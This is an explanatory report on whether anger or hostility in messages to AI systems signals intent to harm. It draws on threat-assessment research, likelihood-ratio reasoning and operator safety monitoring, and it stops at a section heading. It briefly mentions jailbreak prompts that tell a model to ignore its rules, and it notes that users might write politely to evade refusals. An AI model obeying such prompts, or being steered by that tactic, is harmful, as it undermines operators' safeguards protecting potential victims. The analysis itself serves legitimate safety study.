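# Does anger or hostility in a request to an AI system signal intent to do harm?

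## What the question asks and the terms it needs

People who write to AI systems such as ChatGPT or Claude often sound angry, and a small number of them want to hurt someone. The companies that run these systems need to know whether the anger is evidence of intent to do harm, because they have to decide what a model should answer, which accounts to close and when to call the police. The problem is older than AI. Threat assessment is the work of judging whether a worrying person is moving toward an attack, and the police officers, psychologists and school officials who practise it have long argued about how much they can infer from an angry letter or an ugly remark.

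Four invented messages show how much the word "angry" can cover, and how much it can miss:

- The spreadsheet message: "You broke the formula AGAIN. That's four times, you useless f---ing machine. Fix it."
- The letter message: "My ex emptied our account and lied to everyone about it. I hate her and I hope she rots. Write her a letter that tells her exactly what she did to me."
- The parking message: "My ex emptied our account and lied to everyone about it. I hate her and I hope she rots. She changed jobs last month. Find out where she parks."
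- The courteous message: "Good morning. I am preparing a review article on pandemic preparedness and would be grateful for the specific laboratory steps that help an avian flu virus pass between mammals. Many thanks."

Most readers will worry about the parking message and the courteous one. Only one of those two is angry.

### Anger, hostility and intent

Anger is an emotional response to a perceived wrong or obstacle, and it usually passes. Hostility is ill will toward a person, a group or the AI system itself, shown in words or conduct. It can outlast a burst of temper, and it can be calm. Harmful intent is the purpose of injuring others or helping someone injure them. A feeling, a fantasy or a wish is not intent. Stated intent is the purpose a user gives for a request, whether or not it is true. A threat is a statement that the speaker will or may harm someone, though many people who make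 threats never pose a danger.

The writer of the spreadsheet message is angry and hostile, but only toward a piece of software. Companies can use such outbursts to track user frustration. After Anthropic accidentally leaked some of its code in March 2026, developers found that its coding assistant, Claude Code, appears to scan prompts for profanity, insults and phrases like "this sucks". One of those developers, Alex Kim, described the scan in Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* as a product health metric that shows whether users are getting more frustrated from one release to the next. This sort of anger also predicts that a user will give up. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) analysed undergraduates' chat logs and found that messages such as "thats still wrong" were among the strongest signs that a student would not keep going.

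The letter message and the parking message express the same anger and the same hostility toward the ex-partner. Neither contains a threat, since "I hope she rots" is a wish. They differ only in what the writer asks for. People write angry letters all the time, often without sending them. Knowing where she parks would help someone who wants to wait beside her car, but it would also help someone who has to serve her court papers, so even here harmful intent is a suspicion. If the messages were about "landlords" or a religious minority instead, the hostility would target a group, and the intent would be just as uncertain.

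Only the courteous message, which shows no anger or hostility, gives an explicit reason for the request. The stated intent may be true, but a person with harmful intent could easily type the same sentence.

*Uncovering the hierarchical structure of self-reported hostility* reports that psychologists often use anger, hostility and aggression interchangeably, and that some use one word for different things while others use different words for the same thing. The textbook chapter *Anger* notes that experimenters sometimes measure aggression instead of anger. It also treats "hot anger" as another name for hostile aggression, whose goal is to cause someone pain. If a study's definition of anger includes the urge to hurt, anger will predict harm in that study, but a company can't use the result to judge a user who is angry about a spreadsheet.

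Counts of hostile messages can also mix two different acts, insulting the chatbot and asking it for hateful text about a group. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) ran two detectors over about 1.5 million English user messages from 2023, most of them from a site where people compare chatbots. One detector was a list of word patterns for insults, threats and pressure aimed at the assistant. The other was OpenAI's moderation classifier, which looks for toxic content. The classifier's harassment and hate labels covered only about a tenth of the 31,755 messages that the word list caught. A language model read 223 messages that only those labels had caught and judged 8% of them hostile to the assistant. Most of the others asked the assistant for something toxic, such as a racist joke. The number of messages counted as hostile therefore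 depends heavily on the detector.

Swearing was a particularly poor sign of abuse. Only 11.5% of the messages that matched the profanity patterns proved to be abuse of the assistant, since the rest included fiction, role-play and quoted text. Zeng and colleagues also found that insults, threats and similar abuse rose from 0.84% of opening messages to 1.25% by the twelfth. Coercive messages, such as ready-made prompts for getting a model to ignore its rules, were most common in the opening message and fell by half in the next. Their interpretation, which seems right, is that abuse mostly builds up out of frustration during a session, while people who come to misuse the system tend to arrive prepared.

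### What it means for anger to predict harm

To say that anger predicts harmful intent is not to say that it causes it, or that an angry user will probably attack someone. It means that a reader who learns that a message is angry should now give a different probability to harmful intent than before. The useful question is how different, and four quantities settle it. Suppose someone could sort every user into this table:

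| | Harmful intent | No harmful intent |
|---|---|---|
| Writes angrily | a | b |
| Does not write angrily | c | d |

The base rate is how common harmful intent is before anyone looks at the signal: (a + c) divided by everyone. Sensitivity is the share of people with harmful intent who show the signal, a/(a + c). The false-positive rate is the share of people without harmful intent who show it anyway, b/(b + d). The likelihood ratio (LR) compares the two shares:

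LR = P(signal given intent) / P(signal given no intent) = sensitivity / false-positive rate

Medical researchers use the same ratio to judge diagnostic tests. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* gives it as sensitivity divided by one minus specificity, where specificity is the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears. An LR of 1 means the signal carries no information. An LR of 5 multiplies the odds of harmful intent by five, but odds that start very low can still be very low afterward.

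This is why a trait that nearly all attackers share may predict very little. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) examined investigative files on 63 people who had opened fire in public places in the United States, and 94 percent of them were male. Being male therefore has high sensitivity as a sign that someone is a shooter, but its likelihood ratio is only a little under 2, because about half of everyone else is male too.

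The problem is worse for anger, because the study gives only one of the two figures needed to compute an LR. According to the same files, someone had noticed worrying displays of anger in 33% of the shooters, which is roughly a sensitivity. The study has no matching figure for people who never shot anyone, and Silver and colleagues warn readers not to treat the behaviours they list as predictive. They also use "anger" to mean inappropriate displays of an aggressive attitude or temper, which is closer to hostility than to a feeling.

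*The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) compared 125 lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 members of an online survey panel, 706 of whom were asked the more sensitive questions directly. Escalating anger was more common among the terrorists, and so was having expressed a desire to hurt others. But 12.8% of the ordinary respondents had also expressed such a desire, so even if every terrorist had done so, the likelihood ratio (LR) could not exceed 1/0.128, or about 8. Members of the public were more likely than the terrorists to report several supposed warning signs, namely that someone had disrespected them, ignored them or broken a promise to them.

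That reversal is somewhat suspect because the survey respondents described their own lives, while the researchers reconstructed the terrorists' lives from court papers and news reports, and news reports rarely mention broken promises. The panel was also not a representative sample. The basic lesson still holds, because correcting for under-reporting among terrorists would not make disrespect or a wish to hurt someone rare among everyone else.

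Even the false-positive rate is uncertain for angry messages to an AI system. *Men insult AI bots* (heise online) reports a survey by the German industry association Bitkom in which 6% of 1,005 respondents said they had insulted an AI bot. *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* (TechRadar) reports a Tidio survey in which nearly 70% of users admitted to having sworn at a chatbot. Swearing is not quite the same as insulting, and the two surveys may have reached very different people, so neither number deserves much weight. Both also count people who have ever done it. The rate per message is far lower. Zeng and colleagues estimate that 0.9% of user messages in their sample mistreated the assistant, though they caution that a site for testing chatbots is not typical of ordinary use. Anyone who quotes a false-positive rate has to say whether it is per message, per conversation or per person,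 because a large share of harmless people will probably lose their temper at least once over a few years of heavy use.

A calm tone also has a likelihood ratio, which is the share of people with harmful intent who show no anger divided by the share of harmless people who show none. If we take the 33% from the shooter files at face value, 67% of attackers showed no anger that anyone recorded. The ratio for calm then cannot fall below 0.67, however rare anger is among harmless people, so calm would reduce the odds of harmful intent by a third at most. This is only a rough guide, because the 33% comes from what family, friends and colleagues noticed, not from messages to a chatbot, but it suggests that a courteous tone is only weak evidence that a request is harmless.

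According to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, people in medicine generally treat sensitivity and specificity as stable for a given test, while the share of positive results that are correct changes with how common the disease is. But users, unlike tumours, know or can find out how they are being tested. If angry messages bring refusals, people with something to hide have a reason to write politely, so the sensitivity of anger as a sign of harmful intent could fall simply because companies had started to rely on it.

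The other complication is that a model always sees anger together with a request. Suppose the parking message had been polite: "Could you find out where this woman parks? Thank you." If the polite version is about as likely to come from someone with harmful intent, then the anger in the original added no evidence of intent beyond the request itself. Anger might have a high LR across all messages, because angry people ask for worrying things more often, but an LR near 1 among people who ask for the same thing. The second LR is the one that matters for a decision about a particular request.

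### Three kinds of harm

The answer also depends on the type of harm. Violence against a known person, such as a former partner, a relative or a colleague, is by far the most common. In the survey by Clemmow and colleagues, 10.1% of those who answered directly said they had perpetrated domestic abuse. Attacks on the public are much rarer. The FBI counted 160 active-shooter incidents in the United States from 2000 to 2013. Because these base rates differ so much, the same likelihood ratio gives very different probabilities of harm.

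These two kinds overlap. In 64% of the cases Silver and colleagues studied, the shooter had specifically targeted at least one victim. Someone who goes to a former workplace to kill a manager and then fires on whoever else is there has committed both kinds.

Misuse of dangerous technical capabilities covers help with biological or chemical weapons and with cyberattacks. The person asking may have no quarrel with any particular victim. A thief can want to break into bank accounts without being angry, and a request for technical help may read exactly like one from a student or a security engineer. Engineers call a request dual-use when its answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. The grading instructions in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper on how OpenAI trains its models, allow for such requests by having a grader mark the user's intent as definitely benign,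 definitely malicious or unclear. One example of unclear intent is a request for code to recover the user's own account, which would also work on other people's accounts. Neither the three levels nor the examples refer to the user's tone.

### What a model and its operator can see

A model can see the message, the conversation around it and sometimes notes from earlier conversations. The operator, the company that runs the model, can often see more. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag accounts and trained staff who read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. OpenAI wants people to check the flags because automated systems can detect a worrying signal without capturing what the person intends. A message can also look harmless until it is read alongside others, so the company has worked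 to make ChatGPT better at noticing warning signs across a long conversation. Under its criteria, OpenAI can tell the police about a user who never mentions a target, a means or a date.

The operator almost never learns what a user went on to do. The public chat logs that Zeng and colleagues used have no user identifiers, so nobody could follow an abusive user from one session to the next or find out what that user did offline. Such logs therefore can't be used to fill in the table above. OpenAI did learn the outcome in one case. In a letter to the Canadian minister Evan Solomon, OpenAI wrote that it had banned the account of the future Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025, and that "based on what we could see at that time" its reviewers had not found the credible and imminent planning that would have led them to tell the police. The company could review that judgement because the attack became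 national news. When a banned user hurts nobody, the company doesn't hear about it, so the harmless cases needed to calculate a false-positive rate go uncounted.

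## How anger and grievance lead to violence, and how often they do not

### Everyday anger and violent fantasies

Most people get angry often but rarely hurt anyone over it. The psychologist James Averill asked people to describe their own anger, and the book Psychological Self-Help summarises his 1983 findings. Most said they became mildly to moderately angry from several times a day to several times a week. They felt like being verbally aggressive in 82% of cases and were in 49%. They felt like being physically aggressive in 40% of cases and were in 10%, and a third of the physically aggressive cases involved children. In 19% of cases, the angry person was extra friendly instead.

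A later diary study, *What Triggers Anger in Everyday Life*, also found that anger is common. For three weeks, 173 people wrote down their most intense anger of each day. They reported 2,342 episodes, so on a typical day about two people in three reported one.

Mass violence is extremely rare compared with anger. If 230 million American adults had each become angry only once a week from 2000 to 2013, they would have had about 170 billion episodes of anger. There were 160 active-shooter incidents in those years, or roughly one for every billion episodes. Ordinary assaults are far more common, but if Averill's figures are right, even a slap or a shove follows only about one episode in ten.

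Thoughts of killing are common too. When Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets asked undergraduates about them in 1993, 68% described at least one homicidal fantasy, most often because they had felt personally threatened. A follow-up study found nearly the same share. Women's recent fantasies were more likely than men's to be about family members, apparently because men had more fantasies about everyone else, according to part of the abstract reprinted on the blog Bakadesuyo. Times Higher Education's *Theory of the killer-instinct in our genes dismissed as 'bullshit'* reports higher figures from a book by the psychologist David Buss, in which 91% of men and 84% of women had fantasised about killing someone. The headline refers to Buss's evolutionary explanation of murder, and the survey figures don't depend on that explanation.

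If 68% of harmless people have had such a fantasy, then having had one can multiply the odds that someone is a killer by at most 1/0.68, or about 1.5, even if every killer has had one. Telling someone about the fantasy may be stronger evidence, since presumably far fewer people do that.

### Anger as a risk factor

Anger still carries some risk of violence. The MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study followed patients after they left American psychiatric hospitals. Patients who had scored higher in hospital on the Novaco Anger Scale, a questionnaire about how easily and how strongly someone gets angry, were more likely to be violent later.

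The MacArthur researchers sorted patients with a decision tree, which splits people by one risk factor, then splits each resulting group by another. One possible split was between high and low anger scores. They called a final group high-risk if its members had more than a 37% chance of violence, at least twice the rate in the whole sample, and low-risk if the chance was below 9%. Patients with the same anger score could therefore end up in either kind of group, depending on their other risk factors.

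It is also unclear how much anger adds to what an assessor already knows. In a study of 76 inpatients in secure hospitals, 34 were violent within three months. The patients' own reports of their anger predicted who would be violent, but they did not improve on the staff's routine risk ratings. Staff tended to give angrier patients higher ratings, so the ratings probably already took anger into account. Hospitals that measure anger also tend to measure other things. For instance, the forensic hospital in *A Field Study of a Comprehensive Violence Risk Assessment Battery* (Neal, Miller and Shealy, 2015) gave men the Novaco anger scale together with a psychopathy checklist, a guide to past and present risk factors, and questions about imagined violence.

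These results don't transfer easily to chatbot users. Nearly half of the secure-hospital patients were violent within three months, so even a modest signal could identify people who were quite likely to hurt someone. A questionnaire like Novaco's also measures a lasting tendency to get angry, while a single furious message may only reflect a temporary mood. Months of messages from the same person would be more comparable to the questionnaire.

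### Affective and predatory violence

Anger predicts violence only loosely, partly because violence comes in two forms and anger has a different role in each. Affective violence is an impulsive reaction, in a state of high arousal, to a perceived threat or insult. Predatory violence is planned and serves a purpose, often with little visible emotion. The distinction began with experiments on cats. A threatened cat arches its back, shows its teeth and claws and makes a lot of noise, while a hunting cat keeps low and quiet until it strikes.

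The forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy has applied the distinction to people for nearly four decades. Meloy (2025), in *Affective and predatory violence*, sets out ten criteria for telling them apart, most of which fit into this table:

| | Affective violence | Predatory violence |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal | Intense: flushed skin, tense muscles, rapid breathing | Minimal, with nothing for an observer to notice |
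| Emotion | Anger, fear or both | Little or no conscious emotion |
| Trigger | A perceived threat, real or imagined | No immediate threat |
| Goal | To make the threat go away | Many, including revenge, money, sex and ideology |
| Timing | Sudden, and over in seconds or minutes | Hours to years from plan to attack |
| Planning | None | Research, planning and preparation |
| Target | May shift to a bystander | Stays the same |
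| Behaviour beforehand | Shouting, staring, clenched fists | Private ritual, sometimes reconnaissance |

Visible anger fits affective violence much better than predatory violence. In affective violence, anger drives the attack and shouting serves to frighten the threat away, whereas in predatory violence a display of anger would only warn the target.

Meloy writes that domestic violence is mostly affective, as are most violent acts by psychiatric patients. Anger should therefore be most informative about the most common kind of harm, violence against people the attacker lives with or knows. But someone in that state of anger is reacting to a person in front of them and is unlikely to stop and type a request. An AI system might instead see signs of a quarrel an hour before the violence, or of a temper that flares up repeatedly over months.

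An assistant could be more useful to someone who is planning violence, because planning takes information and time. Meloy regards virtually all mass murders as predatory. Mass murderers who survive have reported feeling no emotion during the attack, and witnesses have described targeted attackers as calm and methodical. These accounts are decent evidence about the attack itself but much weaker evidence about the months before it. Revenge, the first goal on Meloy's list, is hard to imagine in someone who was never angry. A person could plausibly be openly furious early on, then quieter once they have decided what to do.

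Meloy calls the theory bimodal rather than categorical, because most acts cluster around one form or the other but some have features of both. He also concedes that brain-imaging evidence for the distinction in humans is still very limited. According to *Predatory violence during mass murder*, prosecution and defence often dispute at trial whether a killing was affective or predatory, because the answer can decide guilt and sentence. A defendant's claim to have been carried away by rage therefore deserves some suspicion.

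### The pathway to violence

Threat assessors call the steps leading up to a planned attack a pathway to violence. The idea draws heavily on work by Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil, who studied people who had attacked or tried to approach American public figures, and by Frederick Calhoun and Stephen Weston, who developed it for threat managers. Training slides from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Warning Behaviors* (2016) list six steps: grievance, ideation, research and planning, preparation, breach and attack. The FBI's files on 63 active shooters give some idea of how often investigators can find evidence of each step.

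A grievance is a sense of having been wronged by someone. Silver and colleagues write that it differs from passing anger because it lasts, "like an injury that fails to heal". They identified a grievance in 79% of the shooters. It was usually personal: 33% believed that someone had wronged them in a relationship or other personal dealings, and 16% had a complaint about their treatment by an employer. Ideology and hate crimes together accounted for less than 7%. In messages, a grievance would probably look like the same complaint about the same person, week after week. The FBI considers it a worse sign when the complaint spreads from one person to an institution or a community, for example from "my supervisor" to "everyone in that building".

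Ideation is the stage at which someone begins to think of violence as an answer. It could show up as a fantasy, a question about whether revenge is ever justified, or admiration for someone who took revenge. A fantasy alone is weak evidence because so many students have had one. Thoughts of violence may also accompany thoughts of suicide. Silver and colleagues found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in 48% of the shooters at some time before the attack, and could rule them out in only five cases.

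Research and planning include choosing a target and learning its schedule and how to reach it. The parking message would belong here if its writer meant to harm the ex-partner. But attackers often don't need to ask for this information. The FBI found that only 10% of the shooters had researched the site and 14% had approached or watched their target, most likely because 73% already had a connection to the place. Shooters with no such connection were more likely to do both. Someone planning to attack their own office might therefore ask a chatbot none of the questions that someone planning to attack a stranger's office might ask. About a fifth of the shooters had studied earlier attacks, though the files were inconclusive for nearly half.

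Preparation means acquiring what the attack requires. Of the shooters, 40% had legally bought a gun for the attack, and 35% already owned one. Where investigators could work out the timing, 77% had spent a week or more planning and 46% a week or more preparing. The most obvious signs of preparation in requests to an AI system would be questions about ammunition or body armour, but hunters and security guards ask them too. Silver and colleagues also found that 30% of the shooters had left a manifesto, a video or something similar to claim credit and explain their motives, and an attacker might well ask an AI system for help drafting one.

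In the breach stage, the person gets past the target's protection or tests whether they can. They might ask about guards, entrances and door codes. Once the attack begins, they have hardly any time to write.

Anger is therefore easiest to see at the beginning of the pathway, where there are the most harmless people. Fewer harmless people reach the later steps, but those steps consist of practical questions, such as when a clinic closes, that someone can ask in any tone.

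Investigators reconstructed the pathway from people who had reached its end, so it doesn't show what share of people with a grievance go on to ideation, or what share of those begin to plan. The progression also isn't always slow and steady. Four of the shooters the FBI studied took less than a day to plan and prepare, although all four had already worried somebody and three had an identifiable grievance.

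### Warning behaviours

In 2012, Meloy and three colleagues proposed a second way of looking at the same period. *The role of warning behaviors in threat assessment* describes eight patterns of behaviour that are evidence of increasing or accelerating risk. Two of them, leakage and directly communicated threats, consist of statements about the violence itself and are covered in the next section. *Some Warning Behaviors Discriminate Between School Shooters and Other Students of Concern*, by Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues, defines the other six roughly as follows. The examples of what each might look like in messages are only guesses.

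- Pathway behaviour is any research, planning, preparation or implementation of an attack. It would appear mostly as practical requests.
- Fixation is an increasingly pathological preoccupation with a person or a cause. The writer might bring every conversation back to the same name and describe that person in ever worse terms.
- Identification is a wish to be a warrior or to resemble earlier attackers, or a belief that one is the agent of a cause. Someone might call himself a soldier or write about a past killer as a model.
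- Novel aggression is a first act of violence that seems unrelated to the planned attack and may be a test of whether the person can do it. It would show only if the person described it.
- An energy burst is an increase in activity related to the target, even if each activity is innocuous. A reader would have to compare weeks, because no single message would look odd.
- Last resort is growing desperation that leaves violence as the only option in the person's mind. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services notes that a loss in love or work often triggers it. The words might sound more hopeless than angry.

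Only one of these definitions, the one for fixation, mentions anger. It lists five signs for assessors to look for: perseveration, strident opinions, growing contempt for the target, an effect on people around the target and, last, an "angry emotional undertone". Someone could show every other warning behaviour without sounding angry.

Two studies have compared people who committed or attempted violence with people who only caused alarm. Meloy and colleagues used court records to compare nine German school shooters with 31 students who had worried the authorities but had no serious intention of attacking. Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, surveyed 257 adults in the United States and Canada who said they had threatened someone. Of these, 133 said they had later committed or attempted violence, and 124 said they had not.

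| Warning behaviour | School shooters | Students of concern | Violent threateners | Nonviolent threateners | Likelihood ratio, threateners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | 100% | 6% | 68% | 19% | 3.7 |
| Fixation | 100% | 16% | 67% | 31% | 2.2 |
| Identification | 100% | 10% | 62% | 16% | 3.8 |
| Novel aggression | 56% | 3% | 62% | 15% | 4.1 |
| Energy burst | 22% | 0% | 65% | 17% | 3.8 |
| Last resort | 78% | 0% | 61% | 19% | 3.3 |

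The German figures exaggerate how well the behaviours would work in practice. The researchers left out any student whom an expert had judged even mildly risky, to make the two groups as different as possible, but a real threat-assessment team spends most of its effort on the cases in between. The 100% for pathway behaviour is also partly a matter of definition, because carrying out an attack ("implementation") itself counts as pathway behaviour.

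The survey avoids the first problem but has others. People were recalling their own behaviour years later, knowing how things had turned out. Almond and colleagues counted pushing, spitting and throwing things as violence, so the results are weak evidence about mass attacks. Of the 133 violent respondents, 24 reported an actual or attempted homicide, a surprisingly high number for people recruited on a website for small paid jobs. Some may have answered carelessly or untruthfully, though the researchers discarded 88 people who gave inconsistent answers.

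With those reservations, a ratio between 3 and 4 for most of the behaviours is more believable than anything from the German study. Fixation had the lowest ratio of the six. When Almond and colleagues entered all six behaviours into one statistical model, only pathway behaviour, energy bursts and novel aggression improved the prediction, each multiplying the odds of violence by about three or four. The fixation result isn't quite a test of anger, because the survey question covered constant thoughts of the target but not the angry undertone. But it suggests that being unable to stop thinking about someone is a weaker sign of violence than having started to act on those thoughts.

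### What attackers had shown beforehand

Research on attackers often begins with what the people around them noticed. Silver and colleagues found an average of 4.7 "concerning behaviours" per shooter, defined as anything that gave someone more than minimal unease about safety or wellbeing. The most common were related to mental health (62%), discord with family, friends or colleagues (57%), leakage of violent intent (56%) and confused thinking or communication (54%). Anger was much less common at 33%, the same as physical aggression.

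The 33% figure covers only planned violence, not people who lash out in a rage, because the FBI left out shootings that seemed spontaneous, such as fights that escalated. Even for planned violence, it is probably too low. The researchers recorded a behaviour only when the files contained evidence that someone had noticed it and worried, and a family that has lived with a man's temper for 20 years may have stopped remarking on it. Some of the anger must also have been recorded under other categories, such as unusual discord with colleagues, which is hard to have without anger. According to the files, 62% of the shooters had a history of abusive, harassing or oppressive behaviour, nearly twice the share whose anger had caused concern.

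Something the shooters said aloud had caused concern in 95% of cases, something they did in 86%, something they wrote in 27%, and their online behaviour in 16%. These attacks took place between 2000 and 2013, and people now put far more of their lives into text, so the last two figures would probably be higher today. Even so, signs that a spouse or a classmate could see may not appear in a chat log.

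The US Secret Service has studied a larger set of attacks, with similar results. Crime in America reproduces key findings from the agency's report on 173 attacks at workplaces, schools, houses of worship and other places. Most of the attackers had behaved in ways that worried people around them, and in many cases those people feared for someone's safety. Many attackers had a history of physical aggression or intimidation. Campus Safety's *Threat Assessments* describes Secret Service findings that more than three-quarters of attackers had experienced stressful events in the year before, and that symptoms of mental illness had played some part in the motives of just under a quarter.

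Like the FBI's figure for anger, these numbers describe only attackers, so we can't calculate a false-positive rate from them. The FBI researchers counted an average of 3.6 stressors per shooter and tried to include only those that had weighed heavily on the person. But they acknowledged that most, if not all, people face similar problems at some point without resorting to violence.

### What comparison groups add

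The Base Rate Study, by Clemmow and colleagues, found that members of the public had been through more stressful situations in the past year than lone-actor terrorists had in the run-up to their attacks. Leaving out the most sensitive items, the public averaged 5.3 and the terrorists 3.2. Members of the public were more likely to have had money trouble, to have felt like a helpless victim and to have been harmed by someone else's negligence. Gaps in the press reports about the terrorists may account for much of the difference, but an enormous amount of information would have to be missing for these ordinary stresses to be strong warning signs.

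The FBI found a grievance in 79% of the shooters it studied, yet almost everyone seems to have had experiences that could give rise to one. Neither study measured how many ordinary people hold on to a sense of injury for years in the way the FBI describes, a figure needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. However, experiences of prejudice or injustice were more common among the terrorists, so some kinds of perceived wrong may be more informative than others.

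Anger distinguishes the terrorists from the public better than stress does. Besides their escalating anger, the terrorists more often showed low self-control, which the survey measured partly by asking people whether they lost their temper easily. Other signs could be much stronger. Only 3.3% of the public respondents said they had access to a stockpile of weapons, so the likelihood ratio for that sign can be at most about 30, compared with about 8 for having expressed a desire to hurt others. The true ratios could be far lower, but these upper limits illustrate why assessors pay so much attention to capability.

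Clemmow and colleagues concluded that no single factor separated terrorists from the public. They also caution against discarding a factor because it is common, since one such as a broken relationship may be essential to understanding a particular case. Most researchers in the field have therefore turned to combinations. *Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence* (2022), which grouped mass murderers and lone-actor terrorists by their patterns of indicators, cites an analysis of 43 stalking trials in which combinations of risk factors explained the violence better than separate factors did. In the survey of threateners, people who became violent reported an average of 5.3 of the eight warning behaviours, compared with 2.1 among those who did not. An assessor who treated two warning signs as an emergency would still be wrong about a great many people.

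The comparisons so far have been between attackers and either the public or people who had made threats. A threat-assessment team needs a different comparison, because nearly everyone it sees has already been reported. Researchers matched 63 active shooters by age and gender with high-risk people whom a federal threat-assessment team had assessed. The shooters' anger had worried people less often than the comparison group's anger had. The shooters were more likely to have gone through a humiliating event. Overall, the people under assessment had shown more worrying behavior than the shooters.

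The most likely explanation for this is selection, because loud, angry people frighten those around them, who then report them. The finding is not evidence that anger makes people safer. Selection can be strong enough to reverse the association between anger and violence. Suppose, for illustration, that 33% of shooters had shown worrying anger. If only 10% of the public had shown it, the likelihood ratio for anger would be 3.3. If 60% of the people referred to a team had shown it, the same 33% of shooters would give a ratio within that group of 33/60, or 0.55, and an angry person in the group would be less likely than a calm one to be a future shooter.

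If a company selects conversations for review because they sound hostile, its reviewers will be in much the same position as that federal team. Nearly everyone whose conversations they read will be angry, so they will need something other than anger to tell who is dangerous.

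## Threats and leakage before attacks

Reviewers who can't rely on anger might look for explicit threats instead. A threat's value as evidence of intent depends on the speaker's relationship to the intended victim and on whether the speaker makes it to that victim or to someone else.

### Making a threat and posing one

In *Threat Assessment*, Fein, Vossekuil and Holden (1995) urged American police officers to distinguish making a threat from posing one. A person poses a threat if they intend to hurt someone and are able to do it. Some people who make threats also pose one, many do not, and some people pose a threat without ever making one.

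Their guide opens with a man who may have belonged to the last group. In April 1993, a few weeks after an anti-abortion activist murdered the doctor David Gunn in Florida, protesters gathered at another doctor's home in Brookline, Massachusetts. When their leader called Gunn's death a tragedy, a furious young man interrupted the prayers and later told her that the killer was a hero. She alerted a police officer that day. The man, John Salvi, shot seven people at two Brookline clinics in December 1994, killing two. The account mentions no threat. Salvi's praise for a murderer was probably a worse sign than his rage, because it resembles the warning behaviour called identification, and many furious protesters never shoot anyone.

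Much of the evidence for the distinction comes from the Exceptional Case Study Project, which the Secret Service ran from 1992 to 1997. It covered all 83 people known to have attacked, or approached in order to attack, a prominent person in the United States between 1949 and 1996. Researchers collected court, medical and other records on everyone and interviewed 24 of them. Fein and Vossekuil (1998) report in *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* that none of the 43 people who carried out an attack had directly threatened the target beforehand. Fewer than a tenth of all 83 had sent a direct threat to the target or the police. But two-thirds had said something to family, friends or colleagues, or written something in a diary, that suggested they were considering an attack.

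Most of these people had a history of explosive, angry behaviour, and almost all had grievances, many of them against a public figure. But they didn't announce their plans to the person they meant to attack. Fein and Vossekuil found that most of them saw the attack as a means to a goal, such as fame, revenge or an end to their own pain. A threatening letter to the White House would only have led agents to investigate them.

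But the figure of zero is somewhat misleading, because the Secret Service investigates people who threaten the president. It must have stopped some of them before they could attack, which left the attacks to people who had made no direct threat. Fein and Vossekuil acknowledge that a prompt response to threats may have prevented attacks, and they tell investigators not to ignore threats. Their study is good evidence that the absence of a direct threat is no reassurance, but much weaker evidence that a threat is harmless.

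The Secret Service found a similar pattern in schools. Its Safe School Initiative (Vossekuil, Fein and colleagues, 2002) examined 37 attacks by 41 current or recent students between 1974 and 2000. Only 17% of the attackers had threatened their targets directly. In 81% of the incidents, at least one other person knew the attacker was considering or planning an attack, and in 59% more than one person knew. Nearly all of these people were friends, schoolmates or siblings, and adults rarely heard about it. Everytown, an American gun-control organisation, cites the agency's 2019 study of school attacks as finding that someone knew of the plan in 77% of cases.

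### Threatening letters to celebrities and politicians

Studies of attackers can't show how often harmless people make threats. The psychiatrist Park Dietz and several colleagues came closer to an answer by studying people who had written disturbing letters to public figures. They compared the letters of those who had also tried to meet the recipient in person with the letters of those who had not.

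*Threatening and Otherwise Inappropriate Letters to Hollywood Celebrities* (Dietz, Matthews and colleagues, 1991) examined about 1,800 letters from 214 people, half of whom had pursued an encounter with the celebrity. Writers who made threats were neither more nor less likely to pursue an encounter than those who didn't. By contrast, *Threatening and Otherwise Inappropriate Letters to Members of the United States Congress* (1991) found that writers who made threats were less likely to pursue an encounter, regardless of the kind of threat or the harm threatened.

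Dietz and Martell's full research report on both groups covers 86 people who wrote to members of Congress, 43 of whom had approached a politician.

| Feature of the letters to Congress | Did not approach | Approached | Likelihood ratio for an approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any threat | 84% | 33% | 0.4 |
| Hate mail | 79% | 37% | 0.5 |
| Attempt to frighten the politician | 77% | 42% | 0.5 |
| Request for rescue, help, valuables or recognition | 30% | 56% | 1.9 |
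| Polite | 41% | 81% | 2.0 |
| Appropriate closing | 17% | 54% | 3.2 |

Writers who made a threat had less than half the odds of approaching that other writers had, and polite writers had twice the odds. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of people who did and did not approach, but estimated that the true share who approach is about 12%. If that share holds for Congress, a writer who made a threat had about a 5% chance of approaching, compared with about 36% for one who didn't.

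Anger in the letters to celebrities gave a similar result. Dietz and Martell found intense or uncontrolled anger in the letters of 16% of the writers who stayed away but only 5% of those who approached. Martell also compared people's first letters with the last ones they sent before an approach. Anger made no significant difference to the odds of an approach in the first letters and lowered them in the later ones. Desperation, such as a sense of having nothing to lose, doubled the odds in the first letters and raised them as much as fourfold in the later ones.

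Dietz and Martell suggest that writing an angry letter may relieve the urge to act. A simpler explanation is that people who want to meet a celebrity or politician usually want something from them. The share of approachers who described the celebrity as a possible spouse more than doubled between their first letter and their last before the approach. *An epidemiological assessment of problematic contacts to members of Congress* (2002), which covered 4,387 cases, likewise found that people who approached had used threatening language less often and were more likely to have asked for help.

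This is a serious limitation because an approach need not involve violence. These studies count a man who comes to a senator's office to beg for help with his pension the same as a man who comes with a gun. A security team can use the results to predict who is likely to show up, which is useful because violence in person requires proximity, but the results don't provide a likelihood ratio for violence.

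Selection may also have exaggerated the effect of politeness. A congressional office probably sends almost any threatening letter to the police, but sends a polite one only if it is very strange or its writer has already turned up in person. Dietz and Martell found psychotic features in 81% of the people in the congressional files who stayed away and 98% of those who approached. These files therefore don't show that an ordinary polite letter is a warning sign.

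### When threats do predict violence

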